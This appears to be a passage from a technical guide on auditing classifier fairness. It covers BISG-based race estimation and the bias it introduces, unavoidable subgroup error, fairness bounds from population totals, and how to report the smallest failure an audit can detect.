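When records don't include race or ethnicity, auditors often guess it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a common method in US health research, uses a person's surname and the make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate their probability of belonging to each of six groups. The auditor can then estimate a group's error rate by weighting each person by their probability of belonging to it.

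Random mistakes in guessing people's group membership usually make the groups' measured error rates more similar. Suppose a model has an error of 30% in one group and 10% elsewhere, and a quarter of the people assigned to the group don't belong to it. The group's measured error is then about 25%. But the guesses may be related to the model's mistakes. If BISG recognizes members best in segregated neighbourhoods, and the model also does worst there, the estimate of the group's error will be too high.

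Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive a formula for the bias in large samples. For error rates it is

bias = [ (1 − w) × v × ε − w × (1 − v) × ε′ ] / P(G),

where w is the weighted estimate for the group and v is the overall error rate. The other two terms describe the guesses. ε is the average of (guessed probability − true membership) among people for whom the model was wrong, and ε′ is the same average among people for whom it was right.

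The auditor can't calculate ε and ε′ without knowing who belongs to the group, but can assume a range for them. If the group is 20% of the population, the overall error is 10%, the weighted estimate is 15%, and ε and ε′ are each within three percentage points of zero, the group's true error is between 11.7% and 18.3%. A bootstrap then widens this interval to allow for sampling error. In large samples, the widened interval has at least its stated coverage if ε and ε′ are within the assumed range.

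In the paper's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced the sampling error but left the bias unchanged. Sampling error was still larger than the bias in most settings, and the researchers expect it to dominate for small groups. But BISG is also least accurate for some small groups. The paper cites an AUC (ranking accuracy) of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest US groups, 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

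Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to an algorithm that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. When the guesses were as accurate as those in a real insurance dataset, the bias in false positive rates was small. Under the deliberately extreme assumption that the guesses had a 20% relative error perfectly correlated with the algorithm's mistakes, the possible ranges for all four groups overlapped.

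An auditor can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. "People to whom BISG gives at least an 80% chance of being Hispanic" is a subgroup with known members, so ordinary bounds apply to it, though not to Hispanic people as a whole.

### High error without unfair treatment

Even a perfectly measured error rate doesn't show why a model does badly on a subgroup. Suppose a test result determines a patient's risk of disease in the same way for everyone. In one group, half the patients have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 95%, so the best possible yes-or-no prediction is wrong 5% of the time. In another, half have a risk of 30% and half have a risk of 70%, so the best possible error rate is 30%. The second group's error rate would exceed a limit of 15%, even though no model using the same information could do better.

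Pfohl and colleagues prove that optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance under any of the six kinds of difference between groups that they study. Than (2026) shows in *No-Free-Fairness* that if some error on a subgroup is unavoidable, any decision rule must trade overall performance against disparity. Equalizing the two error rates in the example would require making worse predictions for the first group.

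To investigate why a model's error in a subgroup differs from its error in the whole population, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the population to resemble the subgroup in some respect, such as its mix of test results. If the model's error in the reweighted population matches its error in the subgroup, the difference in that respect explains the gap. In US census data, differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups when the task was to predict income. They generally didn't when the task was to predict who had public health insurance, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved those predictions for nearly every group.

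When the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way in every group, a model that ignores group membership passes this check however bad it is. A model can therefore pass even when its error gap comes from fitting poorly on inputs where one group is concentrated. A bias bounty requires showing that a better model can be built, which is stronger evidence that the failure is avoidable.

A certificate of failure doesn't prove discrimination when the error is unavoidable, but it is still useful, because a 30% error rate may be reason enough not to rely on the model for patients in that subgroup.

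### Bounds from population statistics alone

Sometimes an auditor has no individual records, only totals. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, published in August, use three figures for each group: its share of the population, the share of its members who are truly positive, and the share the classifier labels positive. They call a classifier fair if its false positive rate is the same in every group and so is its false negative rate. Unfairness is the smallest share of the population whose treatment must differ from a common standard to account for the groups' rates. They combine it with the error rate:

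discrepancy = β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error,

where the auditor chooses β between 0 and 1. Many combinations of false positive and false negative rates can produce the same totals. Their algorithm finds the combination with the smallest discrepancy, so the true value can't be lower.

Their simplest example has two regions of equal size. The last column follows from the totals.

| Region | Truly positive | Labelled positive | Possible error rate |
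|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 50% | 20% to 80% |
| Right | 70% | 70% | 0% to 60% |

If the classifier is as accurate as these totals allow, its overall error is 10%, but it is unfair because all its mistakes are false positives in the left region. If it is fair, its false positive rate must be 35% and its false negative rate 15% in both regions, for an overall error of 25%. The totals are consistent with both cases, but they are enough to establish, without any labelled examples, that the error in the left region is at least 20%, which exceeds a limit of 15%.

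These ranges would be just as wide if the totals covered every person in both regions, because they come from not knowing which people the classifier got wrong. A confidence bound, by contrast, allows for having seen only some of the people. If the totals are estimated from a sample, the auditor has to allow for sampling error as well.

Sabato and Yom-Tov trained over 800 classifiers on US census records, grouped people by the state where they worked, and measured how far the missing information left the lower bound on unfairness below the true value. The bound was typically 48% of the true value for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees. (The paper describes this ratio as the true value divided by the bound, but a lower bound can't exceed the true value.) They calculated both values from the same records, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap.

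The bound is weakest with two groups. Each group's totals give one equation, and a fair classifier has two unknown rates, so some fair classifier will often fit both groups' totals exactly. On a standard income dataset divided by sex, one classifier's true unfairness was 5.1% of the population, but the bound was 0.5%. On the COMPAS data divided by race, another classifier's true unfairness was 10.4%, and the bound was 3.3%. With two groups, a bound near zero is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier is fair.

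### Low power and the smallest detectable failure

An ordinary lower confidence bound near zero may also reflect only a small audit. Kaur calculates how strong the evidence is when 520 harmful prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, produce no harmful responses. This result lowers the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but it lowers the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. It therefore provides almost no evidence about harm that rare.

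An audit should therefore report the smallest failure it could reliably have detected, as JANUS's evaluation did. For a 15% limit, this could be the lowest true error that the audit would have had an 80% chance of showing was above the limit. The following figures use the exact method, with a Bonferroni correction in the last column.

| Members in the sample | Smallest detectable error, one subgroup chosen in advance | Smallest detectable error, one of 20 subgroups |
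|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 37% |
| 200 | 22% | 25% |
| 500 | 19% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 17% | 18% |

An auditor who found nothing among twenty subgroups of 50 could say that the audit would probably have caught an error rate of 37% in any one of them, but could easily have missed a rate of 25%.

The auditor should calculate the smallest detectable error separately for each subgroup, because a single figure for the whole audit would hide the smallest groups. The calculation should depend on the limit, the method and the number of members, not on the error rate observed in the audit. It should also use the effective sample size. If the 50 items in a subgroup chosen in advance are equivalent to only 13 independent ones, as in the template example, the smallest detectable error rises from 31% to about 46%.
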